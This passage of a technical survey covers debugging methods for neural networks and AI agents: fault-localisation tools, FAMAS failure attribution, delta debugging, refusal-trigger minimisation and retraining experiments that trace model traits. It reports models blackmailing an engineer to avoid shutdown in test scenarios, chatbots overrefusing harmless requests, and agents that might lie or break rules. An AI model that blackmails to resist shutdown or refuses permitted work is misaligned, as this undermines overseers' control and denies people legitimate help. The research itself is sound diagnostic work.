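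A symptom may not appear where the mistake is, so Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *DeepDiagnosis*, added rules for tracing symptoms to their causes. Their tool checks for eight symptoms. For example, it flags a layer as dead if more than 70% of its units output zero, and it flags a vanishing gradient if the average gradient size falls below 0.0000001. A decision tree then suggests what to change, such as the learning rate, the starting weights or a layer's activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output).

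Fixed thresholds can miss faults or raise false alarms. *DeepFD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses classifiers trained on normal and faulty training runs. The researchers planted up to five types of fault in each of 233 working programs: an unsuitable loss function, optimizer (the rule for updating weights) or activation function, a bad learning rate, or too few passes through the data. They summarized each run in 160 numbers, such as the average loss and how much it varied, and the classifiers learned to recognize the faults from these numbers. On 58 real faulty programs, DeepFD correctly diagnosed at least one fault in 52% and found a faulty line in 42%, compared with 27% and 23% for the best earlier tools.

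These results look weaker in an independent comparison. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, report that only 9 of DeepFD's 58 real faults could be reliably reproduced. In the others, the code didn't match the original report, the fault didn't show up or the supposed fix didn't work. They added 13 planted faults and tested DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis and two other tools. They left out DeepLocalize because its output doesn't translate into a specific fault. Recall is the share of a program's known faults that a tool names:

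| Tool | Method | Recall, known fix only | Recall, other fixes accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Classifiers trained on planted faults | 0.31 | 0.61 | 278 seconds |
| Neuralint | 23 rules applied to the program, without training | 0.22 | 0.39 | 9 seconds |
| UMLAUT | Rules applied before and during training | 0.21 | 0.25 | 41 seconds |
| DeepDiagnosis | Symptoms detected during training | 0.15 | 0.20 | 14 seconds |

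The second recall column exists because a network can often be repaired in several ways. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix, training each candidate ten times. They found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real one. A tool that suggested one of these gave useful advice, so it was unfair to count it as wrong. The researchers then scored each tool against whichever fix gave it the highest recall, but this favors tools that name many suspects.

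On the 13 planted faults, DeepFD listed an average of 3.2 of its five fault types. Nine of the faults belonged to a type it covers, and it got four of those right, judged against the known fix. Picking the same number of types at random would have found between five and six. The sample is tiny, but these results suggest that much of DeepFD's lead could come from listing so many fault types.

Any of these tools that rely on the training run would probably miss a fault that leaves the loss curve looking normal. DeepDiagnosis reports that a model is correct if it detects no symptom. Cao and colleagues chose real programs with poor accuracy or loss. They also labeled a program as normal when a planted fault did not significantly reduce its accuracy, so DeepFD learned to ignore such faults.

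Such tools would miss many causes of misalignment. The loss still falls when a fine-tuning program fails to hide the user's turns, or when a model learns from bad medical advice. OpenAI similarly says that the goblins did not show up as a worse test score or a spike in a training metric. A tool like Neuralint, which inspects the program itself, could in principle check whether the user's turns are hidden, but somebody would first have to think of that mistake and write a rule for it.

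### The step where an agent run went wrong

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, so one might plan while another searches the web and a third reads files. The log may run to dozens of steps, and a wrong final answer could come from a mistake in any of them. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) presented FAMAS, a method that adapts suspiciousness scores to find the agent and the action responsible.

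One example is a question about the volume of a fish bag in a university paper on feeding a dragon. At step 3 the system ran a web search with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, and it made much the same mistake again at step 21. Given the log, a language model identified step 11, where the words "file not found" appeared, as the source of the failure. FAMAS instead starts by running the same task another 20 times. Some of these runs succeed, and those that do tend to use a better search.

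Two runs seldom describe the same action in the same words, so a language model first converts each log into a list of triples, each made up of an agent, an action and the resulting state. It then groups triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS counts how often each triple occurs in failing and passing runs and calculates its suspiciousness:

$$S = \alpha \times K \times (1+\beta) \times (1+\gamma)$$

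K comes from Kulczynski2, an existing formula that averages the two fractions that Ochiai multiplies. The version used here gives less weight to repeats within a run. The factor γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action, and β is the action's share of everything the agent did. The factor α rises with the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run.

Only K uses the outcomes of the runs, and α can easily outweigh it. With the published settings, α is 1 for an action that occurs once and about 7.6 for one that occurs twice. Suppose that half of the runs fail. An action that occurs in every run has a K of 0.75, while one that occurs in all the failing runs and none of the passing runs has a K of 1. The first action doesn't distinguish failing runs from passing ones, but it would still rank far above the second if the agent had repeated only the first. FAMAS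 therefore partly detects repetition, which suits cases where a stuck agent keeps trying the same bad search better than cases where a single bad step ruins the run.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which three human experts had marked the responsible agent and action. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated systems and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 65. The 12 baselines were random choice, six ways of asking GPT-4o to read the log (three of which also gave it the correct answer to the task) and five standard suspiciousness formulas. A method had to rank the right answer first, without ties:

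| Method | Agent, all runs | Action, all runs | Action, short runs | Action, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once, given the answer | 55% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the answer | 35% | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| Ochiai | 54% | 22% | 20% | 26% |
| FAMAS | 58% | 29% | 24% | 41% |

FAMAS did best overall, but its advantage came from the long runs. On the short runs, it found the right action in 30 of 126 cases, only six more than random choice would. GPT-4o did slightly better on these when it was given the answer. The multipliers account for most of the gain on the long runs, since Kulczynski2 alone found 24% of the actions there.

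Tarantula found the right action in only 2% of runs. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to tasks where no rerun succeeded, so the formula had no successful runs to compare with the failed ones. The other formulas still rank actions in such cases, but the ranking mostly reflects how often each action recurs.

A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and about four hours for a long run. Most of that time went into rerunning the task and processing the logs. Using five reruns instead of 20 reduced the number of correct actions from 54 to an average of 46, which may be a reasonable trade for the time saved.

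The experts' labels are also open to question. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and takes the earliest if there are several. An expert who reads a log can only estimate what a correction would have done. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, instead inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the cases where the outcome changed to failure, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

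*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations. Language models had scored near chance on Who&When, but they found many of these explanations when sampled repeatedly. The argument is reasonable and fits the results for the training-program tools when other fixes counted as correct. But accepting more answers also makes lucky guesses more likely, so a fair comparison should score random guesses the same way.

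FAMAS counts a run as passing if the task succeeds, even if an agent lied or broke a rule to get the right result, so using it on misaligned behavior would require a different definition of failure. An investigator could have a judge mark the runs that contain the misbehavior, and FAMAS might then find the step where it began, but not why it happened. An agent may write a misleading message because of its instructions, something another agent told it or a habit it learned in training. All 20 reruns use the same trained model, so comparing them can't show where such a habit came from.

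## Shrinking a failing input with delta debugging

The prompt that sets off a misbehavior may be thousands of words long, and most of those words may have nothing to do with it. Delta debugging finds the ones that matter by removing pieces of the failing input, testing what is left, and keeping every removal that doesn't stop the failure. A suspiciousness ranking is based only on observed runs, but delta debugging changes the input at each step, so it can show that the failure depends on a particular piece.

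In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) automated the shortening of bug reports, which volunteers were doing by hand for the Mozilla web browser. More than 370 reports were still waiting to be shortened. In one, the browser crashed when a user printed a certain web page. With 139 automated tests, their program cut the page from 896 lines of HTML to one and the user's actions from 95 to three.

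### The algorithm step by step

Their algorithm, called ddmin, needs an input divided into elements, such as lines or words, and a test that checks whether a given subset of the elements still produces the failure. A subset "fails" if it does. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the current input into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part by itself. If one fails, keep only that part and go back to step 1 with n = 2.
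3. Otherwise, test each complement, meaning everything except one part. If a complement fails, keep it and go back to step 1 with n reduced by one (but never below 2), so that the parts stay the same size.
4. If nothing has failed, double n, or set it to the number of remaining elements if that is smaller, and go back to step 1.
5. Stop when every part is a single element and nothing fails.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning it still produces the failure but no longer does if any single element is removed. The last round guarantees this because it tries removing each element on its own.

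Suppose that an input has eight elements and fails only if elements 3 and 6 are both present. Skipping sets that it has already tested, ddmin needs 16 tests:

| Tests | Parts | Sets tested | Result | Elements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | Both pass | All eight |
| 3–6 | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | All pass | All eight |
| 7 | 4 | {3,4,5,6,7,8} | Fails | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
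| 8–9 | 3 | {3,4,7,8}, {3,4,5,6} | The second fails | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 10–13 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | All pass | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 14–15 | 4 | {4,5,6}, {3,5,6} | The second fails | 3, 5, 6 |
| 16 | 3 | {3,6} | Fails | 3, 6 |

An ordinary binary search would get stuck after two tests, because each half contains only one of the two elements. The complements are large enough to contain both, and whenever one fails, the algorithm can discard the part left out of it.

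The number of tests ddmin needs depends heavily on the input. If one element causes the failure and every set containing it fails, ddmin works like a binary search and needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests for n elements. In the worst case, nothing fails until the parts are single elements, which takes up to $2 + 4 + \dots + 2n \approx 4n$ tests. After that, only the last complement fails in each round, so the algorithm discards one element at a time, which takes another $2(n-1) + 2(n-2) + \dots + 2 = n^2 - n$ tests. The total is $n^2 + 3n$. For 1,000 elements, the best case is about 20 tests and the worst about a million.

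### Narrowing the difference between two cases

Confirming that each of m elements is needed takes at least m tests, so even an efficient search takes many tests if the answer is large. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a second form of delta debugging that avoids this by narrowing the difference between a passing case and a failing case. Each step tests a set between the two, which replaces the failing case if it fails and the passing case if it passes.

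In the example with eight elements, the search can start with the empty set as the passing case. The set {1,2,3,4} passes, so it replaces the empty set. Next, {1,2,3,4,5,6} fails, and then {1,2,3,4,5} passes. The last two sets differ only in element 6, so the search ends after three tests instead of 16. For $n$ elements, it needs about $\log_2 n$ tests if every test clearly passes or fails.

The failure needs element 3 as much as element 6, but the answer leaves out element 3 because both of the final cases contain it. If the search had started with {5,6,7,8}, it would have returned element 3 and left out element 6. An investigator therefore has to consider the difference between the two cases together with everything they share.

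Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the same paper, compares the two forms on a 755-character program that crashed a C compiler. Shrinking the program to 77 characters took more than 700 tests. The second form took 59 tests and found a two-character difference that assigned a new value to a variable. For a language model, the passing case could be a similar prompt that gets a good answer.

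### What the search assumes

In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) had already found both elements of the same example in seven tests. That algorithm searches each half of the input while leaving the other half in place. It is faster because it assumes that every test gives a clear result, that adding elements to a failing set never makes the failure go away, and that there is only one cause. Its successor, ddmin, returns a 1-minimal set even if the last two assumptions are false, but the set may then not mean what the investigator expects.

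Delta debugging works best when test results are reliable. Some subsets can't be tested properly, for example because half a program doesn't compile. The algorithm ddmin treats these results as "not failing", which requires extra tests and may leave unnecessary elements in the final result. Random results are more dangerous. Suppose a trigger produces a misbehavior in 30% of answers, prompts without it do so in 2%, and each test samples one answer. A set that contains the trigger will pass 70% of the time, so the algorithm will often keep words it could have removed. Worse, a set without the trigger will sometimes fail, and the algorithm will discard the trigger. In 50 tests of such sets, the chance of at least one false failure is 64%. Sampling more answers per test makes both errors rarer but takes proportionally more computation.

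**Adding elements keeps a failing set failing.** If this assumption holds, no smaller subset of a 1-minimal set can fail. If one did, adding back all but one of the missing elements would give a failing set one element smaller than the result, and ddmin would have found it. If the assumption is false, the algorithm can stop much too early. For example, a compiler may crash on a program with or without a pair of parentheses but reject it if only one of them is missing. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, ran a close relative of ddmin on a C program of about 95 kilobytes that crashed a compiler. It stopped at 45,061 bytes, at which point no single byte could be removed. Their tool, which learns from the test results which pieces belong together, reached 151 bytes with about 1% as many tests.

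The search can also change why the input fails. In an example from Zeller's draft, a program fails if an HTML tag is opened but never closed. The input `<A></A><B>` fails because `<B>` is never closed. Delta debugging may shrink it to `<A>`, which fails only because the search removed `</A>`.

If an input has several independent causes of failure, ddmin returns one of them. The original Mozilla page contained several tags that could each crash the browser, and the shortened page contained one. As with duplicate training examples, removing only that tag from the original page would not have prevented the crash. An investigator can find the other causes by removing the first from the original input and running the search again.

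A loose definition of failure makes it easier to confuse different causes. Zeller fed random characters to the text formatter TROFF until it crashed. One 10,000-character input shrank to 3 characters when any crash counted as the failure, but only to 393 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program. The shorter input had apparently triggered a different bug. For language models, the equivalent would be counting any harmful answer as a failure when the original problem was, say, a particular lie.

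### Code models that ignored the bug

Researchers first used delta debugging on neural networks for code, where they treated the network's prediction as the "failure" to preserve. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained three types of network to recognize programs with security vulnerabilities. They took each vulnerable program that a network had classified correctly and removed pieces as long as the network still classified it as vulnerable. Then they checked whether the vulnerability was still there. They considered only reduced programs that compiled, and rejected any in which the removals had created a new bug.

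In many cases, the shortened program no longer contained the vulnerability. On one set of artificial programs, the best network detected 99.7% of the vulnerable ones, but this fell to 62.7% when a detection counted only if the shortened program still contained the vulnerability. On real code from GitHub, the detection rate for the same type of network fell from 69.8% to 60.8%. Suneja and colleagues conclude that the networks had picked up quirks of the datasets.

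This conclusion is plausible, but the test may be too harsh. It shows that a network can raise an alarm without the bug, but not that the bug has no effect when it is present. The search also tries many odd-looking variants and keeps those that raise an alarm, so it will tend to find false alarms even if they are rare.

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) found similar shortcuts in four other models. Two predicted the name of a Java method from its code, and two looked for variables used in the wrong place. On average, the search could remove 61% to 94% of the removable tokens without changing a correct prediction. One model correctly named a method "onCreate" and still did so when almost nothing was left except a call to another method with that name. The search could shorten the code about as much for wrong predictions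 as for correct ones, so how little code a model needs doesn't indicate whether its prediction is right.

### Words that trigger a refusal

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, a problem known as overrefusal. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging to find which words cause these refusals. The method removes whole sentences from a refused prompt until one is left, and then removes words. It tests only complements, meaning what remains after a piece is removed. A small language model, Qwen3Guard, classifies each response as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human experts on 394 of 400 responses. The researchers set the temperature to zero to make the verdicts more stable.

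One refused prompt was "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which asks how to stop a program written in the Python programming language. The search reduced the prompt to the word "kill". After a rewriting model replaced it with "terminate", the chatbot answered the question.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the much smaller Gemma-3-1b. The search took an average of 11 model calls for prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of short, harmless requests, and 18 for the longer prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark. Each test takes little compute because it only requires running the model, and there is little to search in prompts of 8 to 18 words.

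To repair the refused prompts, GPT-4o rewrote only the words that the search had found. On average, the models then answered 86% of the XSTest prompts and 52% of those from OR-Bench. When GPT-4o could rewrite the whole prompt, the figures were 83% and 64%. Changing a few words in an otherwise identical prompt is an intervention, and it worked often enough to show that many of these words mattered. Zhou and colleagues don't report rewriting a different phrase of the same length, which would have been a useful control.

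Nearly half of the OR-Bench refusals persisted after the repair. Some of these prompts probably contained a second trigger, and in others the replacement may have been no less suspicious than the text it replaced. Some of the refusals may also have been right, so getting a model to answer isn't always an improvement. For example, OR-Bench includes a supposedly harmless request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate.

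Zhou and colleagues also used the triggers to create new tests. They had GPT-4o write harmless requests around two triggers on a similar subject, such as a question about misleading an audience during a magic show, and used two other models to remove any that were actually harmful. The six models refused 38% to 77% of the requests built from OR-Bench triggers, compared with 29% to 70% of the original OR-Bench prompts.

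The results for Qwen3-30b suggest that adding words to a failing prompt often stops it from failing. Each trigger had caused a refusal by itself, but when GPT-4o built a harmless request around one, Qwen3-30b refused only 30% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-4o could separate or reorder the trigger's words. Still, context evidently matters, and delta debugging removes it. Without the words "for a security awareness training exercise", a request to "create misleading" material looks worse. So the model may refuse the fragment for a different reason than it refused the full prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the result a minimal sufficient trigger, not the unique root cause.

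### How much of a prompt a model needs

The same search can identify which parts of a prompt produce behavior developers want. Developers often include worked examples in a prompt, a practice called few-shot prompting. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) took a 1,749-character example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They kept shortening it as long as a model still produced the same formulas for two new pairs of requests.

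To catch unstable answers, the search ran each successful test again. If the second result differed, it marked the test as unresolved and didn't accept the removal. Across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, each tested at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the search removed an average of 65% of the example, ranging from 38% with Mistral-Small-24B to 87% with Llama-3.3-70B.

Checking twice wasn't always enough. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each model ten more times on its own shortened example, only four of the six models were right every time at temperature 0, and only three at temperature 0.5. An investigator who has found a minimal trigger should test it many more times before trusting it.

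The shortened examples also depended on the model. At temperature 0, the researchers gave each one to the other five models. In 22 of the 30 combinations, the second model produced usable formulas, which were 78% accurate on average. The example shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b didn't work on any other model, but a longer version found for the same model at temperature 0.5 worked on all five. The search can therefore identify different parts as essential from run to run as well as from model to model. The study covers only one example and one task, so the percentages may not apply to other prompts.

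### What a minimal trigger explains

A minimal trigger shows which part of the input is enough to set off a behavior, but not why the model learned to react that way. A model might refuse a question containing "kill" because its fine-tuning data paired the word with refusals, or because a reward favored caution. In a commercial service, a separate filter might have blocked the question before it reached the model. Zhou and colleagues saw only prompts and responses, so their method can't distinguish these explanations.

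For example, shrinking a prompt that made OpenAI's model mention goblins might have led staff to the Nerdy instructions, but not to the reward that made goblins more likely during training.

A trigger can still help investigators search for a behavior's origin, because it gives them something specific to look for in the training data. They can also run delta debugging on the training data itself, although each test requires training a model.

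## Finding the responsible training stage and data by retraining

When one way of training a model produces the misbehavior and another doesn't, delta debugging can narrow down which difference between them is responsible, just as it can with two prompts. Each test trains a model on a hybrid of the two and measures its behavior, which can take hours or days, while testing a prompt takes seconds. It therefore makes sense to start with whole training stages and to search within a stage only once it looks responsible.

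### Comparing checkpoints

If developers saved a checkpoint after each training stage, they can find where a behavior appeared by running the same evaluation on every checkpoint and looking for a jump. This requires no further training. Sun, Conmy and Engels did this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They measured the model's values, meaning the considerations that influence its answers to questions with no single right answer. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

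*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the test in more detail. It has 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A language model judged which value each answer favored, and the researchers ranked the values at five checkpoints. RL barely changed the ranking, perhaps because Olmo's RL rewarded only answers that a program could check. The preferences in the DPO data do seem to matter, because when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a smaller version of that data, the values associated with refusing rose in the ranking. But many safety-related values correlate with refusing, so the test may mostly measure how readily the model refuses.

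Checkpoints saved during a stage can show when in that stage a behavior changed. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

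Preference training on a standard dataset generally changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values. Preference training did reshape the models when the pairs expressed clearly different values. The researchers call the changes from the standard dataset minimal, which slightly understates them, since one training method made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive.

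An early jump shows when a model changed but doesn't identify the examples responsible. If the examples come in random order, the first 9% are a random sample of the dataset, and a different 9% might have had the same effect. An investigator with 1,000 checkpoints could find a jump in about ten evaluations by repeatedly halving the search range, but only if the behavior appears once and then stays. Olmo's safety-related values rose and then fell, so comparing only the base model with the finished one would miss much of the change.

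### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared training stages in commercial models. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only Gemini's SFT, and compared the resulting models with the production models. The evaluations included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. They also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

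The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across the evaluations. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and SFT together, rather than later stages such as RL, cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The comparison can't show this because both models had the same pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's RL for safety might be weak, or that the evaluations might miss the properties that RL changes. If the RL is weak, the result provides evidence about Google's training but little about RL in general.

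The comparison shows that RL on these models is not necessary for their behavior, but the behavior could still have started in RL on an earlier model. Developers often use an existing model (the teacher) to generate SFT responses that the new model (the student) learns to imitate, which is called distillation. A habit that RL created in the teacher can then reach the student through SFT, much as mentions of goblins got into OpenAI's fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

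Anthropic came to a different conclusion about Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training generalized badly, or the safety training had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training at the time was ordinary chats, while the blackmail scenario had the model working as an agent with tools.

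To test this, they changed one stage at a time. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large, carefully made set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. RL reduced misalignment further, whether or not the model had been trained on the documents, which is good evidence that RL wasn't the source.

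The evidence that pretraining was the source is weaker. The documents show that a better starting point prevents blackmail, but they do not show that stories about evil AIs caused it. The pretraining experiments of Tice and colleagues leave the same doubt. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that those experiments did not cover the largest models or realistic agent tasks, so Anthropic's results on Claude are a useful addition.

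### Hybrids of two training pipelines

If SFT is responsible for a trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the SFT responses that show it. Google DeepMind found that this often works surprisingly poorly, and investigated why in a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). The possible explanations fall into four groups:

- The remaining responses still carry the trait, either in forms too mild for the filter to notice or through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data.
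- The model infers from the data what sort of assistant it is, and that sort of assistant has the trait.
- The prompts are the problem, because they either push the model toward the trait or say too little about how to behave in the test situation.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To choose between them, the researchers developed a method called post-training diffing, which requires one training pipeline that produces the trait and another that doesn't. They used the pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, which differ in their base models, SFT prompts and SFT responses. They then kept Gemini's base model and replaced the other parts.

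The researchers first train the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts and responses. If the trait survives, it may come from pretraining, or neither set of prompts may cover the behavior well enough. Next, they train the base model on Olmo's prompts with responses from a Gemini model. If the trait survives this time, Gemini's own prompts aren't needed to produce it. If a trait disappears in the first model but survives in the second, the responses must cause the difference, because everything else is the same. The researchers can then mix the two sets of responses to find out which ones matter.

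They studied three traits. For blackmail, they measured how often the model attempted it in a modified version of the shutdown scenario. For date confusion, they asked the model to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. For negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate its distress from 0 to 10.

The experiment used 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data. Olmo's original responses came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the researchers generated new sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. These are the main results for the Gemini 3 Flash base model:

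| SFT prompts | SFT responses | Date confusion | Blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | Present | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present | Present | Reduced |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | Largely gone | Largely gone | Reduced |

Pretraining is not a sufficient cause of date confusion or blackmail, because the same base model loses both traits when it learns from Olmo's responses. Gemini's prompts are not a necessary cause of either trait. Students trained on responses from Kimi and GLM tended to resemble their teachers, which supports the same conclusion. The resemblance was loose, though, as students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

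Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because it is thought to need a teacher and student with the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. Negative emotion followed a different pattern, falling when the prompts changed regardless of which model answered them. Google DeepMind takes this difference as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" that carries all three traits.

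One weakness is that Olmo rarely recognized the opportunity for blackmail, so it may have lacked the ability to blackmail rather than the tendency. The Gemini base model trained on Olmo's responses also recognized the opportunity slightly less often. But even when it did recognize the opportunity, it had the lowest blackmail rate, so lack of ability can't fully explain its low rate.

### Swapping responses and dropping them

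Google DeepMind's method follows the same logic as delta debugging, which narrows down the difference between a passing case and a failing one. Olmo's responses to the 10,000 prompts can serve as the passing case and Gemini's as the failing case, with each hybrid taking its answer to each prompt from one set or the other. Google DeepMind doesn't call its method delta debugging, and the researchers guessed which responses to exchange instead of leaving that to an algorithm.

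They began with random mixtures. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail emerged with fewer of them and varied more. A smooth rise is a poor fit for ddmin, the shrinking algorithm, which needs each test to pass or fail. If date confusion were proportional to the share of Gemini responses, and a quarter of the full rate counted as a failure, ddmin would discard half of the Gemini responses, then half of the rest, and finish with an arbitrary quarter.

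The researchers then exchanged particular groups of responses. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo response involved roleplay, and in 734 at least one response mentioned a date. The results were the same for the roleplay prompts and blackmail as for the date prompts and date confusion:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
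| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini's | Present |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo's | Absent |

Swapping the responses to 5% or 7% of the prompts was enough to add or remove the trait. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect.

This makes any search that works by removing data unreliable. Delta debugging could discard the 540 roleplay prompts as irrelevant, even though replacing their responses stops the blackmail. As with two duplicate training examples, either of two sets of responses can be enough to cause the behavior. Gemini's roleplay responses produce blackmail when the other responses come from Olmo, and Gemini's other responses produce it when the training data contains no roleplay responses to counter them.

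A swap removes Gemini's answer and adds an example of a different behavior. Removing the answer achieves little by itself, so much of the swap's effect must come from the added example. Changing the teacher for the roleplay prompts removes the blackmail, so the choice of teacher fits the definition of a root cause better than the mere presence of Gemini's responses, which can be deleted without removing the blackmail.

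Google DeepMind compares swapping responses to activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation in the model with one from another run. Dropping examples is more like setting the activation to zero. It also changes the mix of prompts and the size of the training set, which swapping keeps the same. With swapping, researchers can replace most of the responses without leaving so few examples that the model overfits. A swap also changes the model more than dropping an example does, so its effect is easier to measure.

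The result is more convincing for date confusion than for blackmail. The researchers also tried three other groups of responses: refusals, refusals from one safety dataset, and responses that mentioned being in a simulation. None affected date confusion more than a random mixture would. Almost all affected blackmail, including the refusals from the safety dataset, which covered only 89 prompts. Google DeepMind's suggestion that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay is plausible, but roleplay responses are evidently only one of several groups that can pass the behavior on.

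It is also unclear how the model still learns the trait when the prompts are dropped. Mild forms of the trait in other responses could be enough to teach it, or the model could be inferring a whole character from them. The team has not tried swapping responses on Gemini's own SFT prompts, so the finding applies to a small reconstruction of Gemini's training and may not fully describe the original.

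Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also found that filtering out bad behavior reduced misalignment much less than changing what the model learned from the remaining responses. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling their misalignment tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well, and the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used new responses, generated under extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasoning more often.

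### How many training runs a search needs

The Gemini researchers tested five groups of prompts with up to four runs each, or about 20 runs. They could manage with so few because they guessed well. An algorithm that starts without guesses may need far more. For 25,000 training examples, ddmin needs about 29 runs in the best case and 625 million in the worst:

$$2\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 29 \qquad 25{,}000^2 + 3 \times 25{,}000 = 625{,}075{,}000$$

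At one hour per run, the worst case would take about 71,000 years. The best case assumes that a single example causes the behavior no matter how little other data the model trains on. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, which might not answer questions properly after training on a handful of examples. Swapping avoids this problem because the training set never shrinks.

Random variation between runs means that more runs are needed. Suppose this variation makes 5% of tests give the wrong result. Over 29 tests, the chance of at least one wrong result is $1 - 0.95^{29}$, or 77%. Training three models per test and taking the majority result would reduce that chance to about 19%, but would require 87 runs. Training five per test would reduce it to about 3%, with 145 runs. Post-training took about nine days for the largest Olmo 3 model, so repeating all of it 145 times on the same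 hardware would take more than three and a half years.

Searching larger pieces greatly reduces the maximum number of runs. If the 25,000 examples came from 20 source datasets and the search treated each dataset as one element, it would need at most 460 runs, but it would identify datasets rather than individual examples.

Finding the cause is also harder when there are several at once. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) considered using delta debugging to find mislabeled training data, but found it unclear how the method could search all the possible subsets, since several wrong labels usually contribute to one error.

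Group testing instead changes many elements at once and compares results across groups to find which elements matter. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses it to estimate each example's Shapley value. The number of models to train grows roughly as $N(\log N)^2$ for N examples, compared with $N^2 \log N$ for a simpler method. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number for 25,000 examples from about 6.3 billion to 2.6 million, which is still far too many language models to train.

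In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) further reduced the number of models needed by assuming that only a few examples are responsible. They trained models on random subsets of the data, measured the behavior of each, and fit a regression that predicts the behavior from which examples were present, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. With $N$ training examples, $k$ of which matter, the number of models needed grows only as $k \log N$.

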